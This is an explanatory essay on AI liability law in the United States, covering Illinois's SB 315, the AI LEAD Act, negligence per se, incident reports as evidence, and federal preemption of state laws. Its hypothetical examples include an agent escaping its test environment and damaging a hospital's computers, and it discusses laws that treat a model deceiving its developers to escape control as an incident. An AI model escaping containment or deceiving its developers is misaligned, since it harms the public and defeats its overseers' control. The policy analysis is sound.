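Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, makes the largest frontier developers publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law has no private right of action. Only the state can enforce it. That prevents a wave of suits over late paperwork, but it leaves oversight of the audits to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If both are short of staff or friendly to the industry, the people a developer puts at risk can't sue to enforce the law.

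The AI LEAD Act would let federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. In cases like those against Character.AI, it would end most arguments over arbitration clauses and $100 caps, because contract terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could collect from the deployer, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits.

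The bill would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury. Defendants would challenge that as unfair because they couldn't have adjusted their conduct or insurance to a rule that didn't yet exist. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

### How a safety rule helps a plaintiff

A plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to persuade a jury what a careful company would have done, but may not need to if the company broke a safety statute. In 1920 New York's highest court held that driving a buggy after dark without the lights the law required was negligence in itself. Most states follow that rule, which lawyers call negligence per se. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is only evidence of negligence, which the company can try to rebut.

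The plaintiff must still prove that the breach caused the injury. The statute must also have been meant to prevent that kind of harm. In an 1874 English case, a shipowner hadn't built the pens that the law required for livestock, and a storm washed some sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease.

The sheep case matters for AI because the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are about catastrophes. If OpenAI skipped an audit that Illinois required, the victims of an agent that shut down a power grid could rely on that breach, but a family whose son died by suicide probably couldn't. SB 243, however, requires chatbot companies to have a suicide procedure, and California wrote that rule for families like this one.

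Violating a safety regulation usually hurts a company's case more than complying with it helps. Courts usually treat a regulation as a minimum, so a developer that passed every required test may still have been careless. The AI LEAD Act would take this approach. Breaking a safety rule would make a product defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed, while compliance would count as evidence for the developer without deciding the case. Lawmakers who think that is too harsh could have compliance create a presumption in the developer's favor that the plaintiff must overcome, as Texas does for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. That gives careful companies some security and still lets a jury hear that a standard was out of date.

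Plaintiffs can use incident reports to prove what a company knew. Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent escaped its test environment, and in June another agent escapes in the same way and damages a hospital's computers. The March report would make it very hard for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the June accident. It would also support a claim for punitive damages.

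A company that expects its incident reports to be used against it in court will be tempted to describe incidents vaguely or decide that they don't need reporting. Railways must file accident reports, but since 1910 Congress has barred injured people from using them as evidence in damages suits over those accidents. Plaintiffs can still prove the same facts from other records. A similar rule for AI might make reports franker, but victims who don't know about an incident need to see the report, even if a jury doesn't.

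How much the reports contain depends on how a law defines a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. The federal draft counts some events as incidents even if they cause no actual harm, so it would cover more near misses. But it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developers to escape control, which the state laws include. Weil's plan for catastrophic risk would need reports of both near misses and this kind of deception.

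### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can choose to displace state law more widely. This is called preemption. Most American tort law is state law, so a badly worded federal safety statute could end lawsuits that its sponsors meant to preserve.

Federal law has blocked some lawsuits over medical devices. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst in his artery during an operation in 1996. A 1976 statute forbids states to impose "requirements" on approved devices beyond the federal ones. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a jury's verdict would impose such a requirement, so Riegel lost without any court deciding whether the catheter was defective. A year later the Court let a musician who had lost an arm to an anti-nausea drug keep her award, because Congress hadn't written a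 similar clause for drug labels.

The Great American AI Act would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that state rules on the use of AI would remain in force, as would general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. SB 243 would probably remain too, because it governs how a chatbot treats its users. Federal frontier laws would replace those in California, New York and Illinois.

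The draft's safety rules have since moved into the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A defendant could argue, as Medtronic did, that a verdict for failing to test a model properly is such an obligation. If a judge agreed, families would lose both the claim and the state rules they could have cited to prove it.

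Even a narrower preemption clause would weaken some cases. If federal law displaced the Illinois audit requirement, a plaintiff could no longer use a missed Illinois audit as evidence, and the state would stop collecting its own incident reports. Federal duties might fill the gap. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes public safety plans, outside audits, and incident reports to both federal and state regulators. But plaintiffs can't always build a case on a company's dealings with a federal agency. In 2001 the Supreme Court blocked state claims that a company had lied to the Food and Drug Administration to get a device approved, and an AI developer that filed a false incident report with a federal regulator might cite that decision in its defense.

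Companies want preemption partly because they would rather satisfy one audit than fifty. That is a reasonable argument for preempting state rules on audits and report forms, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some of them, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It is a poor reason to displace tort claims, which don't require companies to fill in forms. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

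The President can't displace state law on his own. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous and to consider withholding grants from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order puts pressure on state legislatures but gives companies no defence in injury suits.

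By November, the House drafts had moved towards preserving state laws. Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws and override only weaker ones. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators had been discussing a federal duty of care alongside a block on state laws about certain risks, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report.

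The safest wording for a federal act would state that nothing in it displaces state injury claims, whether they rest on statutes or judges' decisions. A federal safety rule would then help plaintiffs in every state. Even in a state with no AI law, a family could show a jury that the developer had skipped a federally required test.
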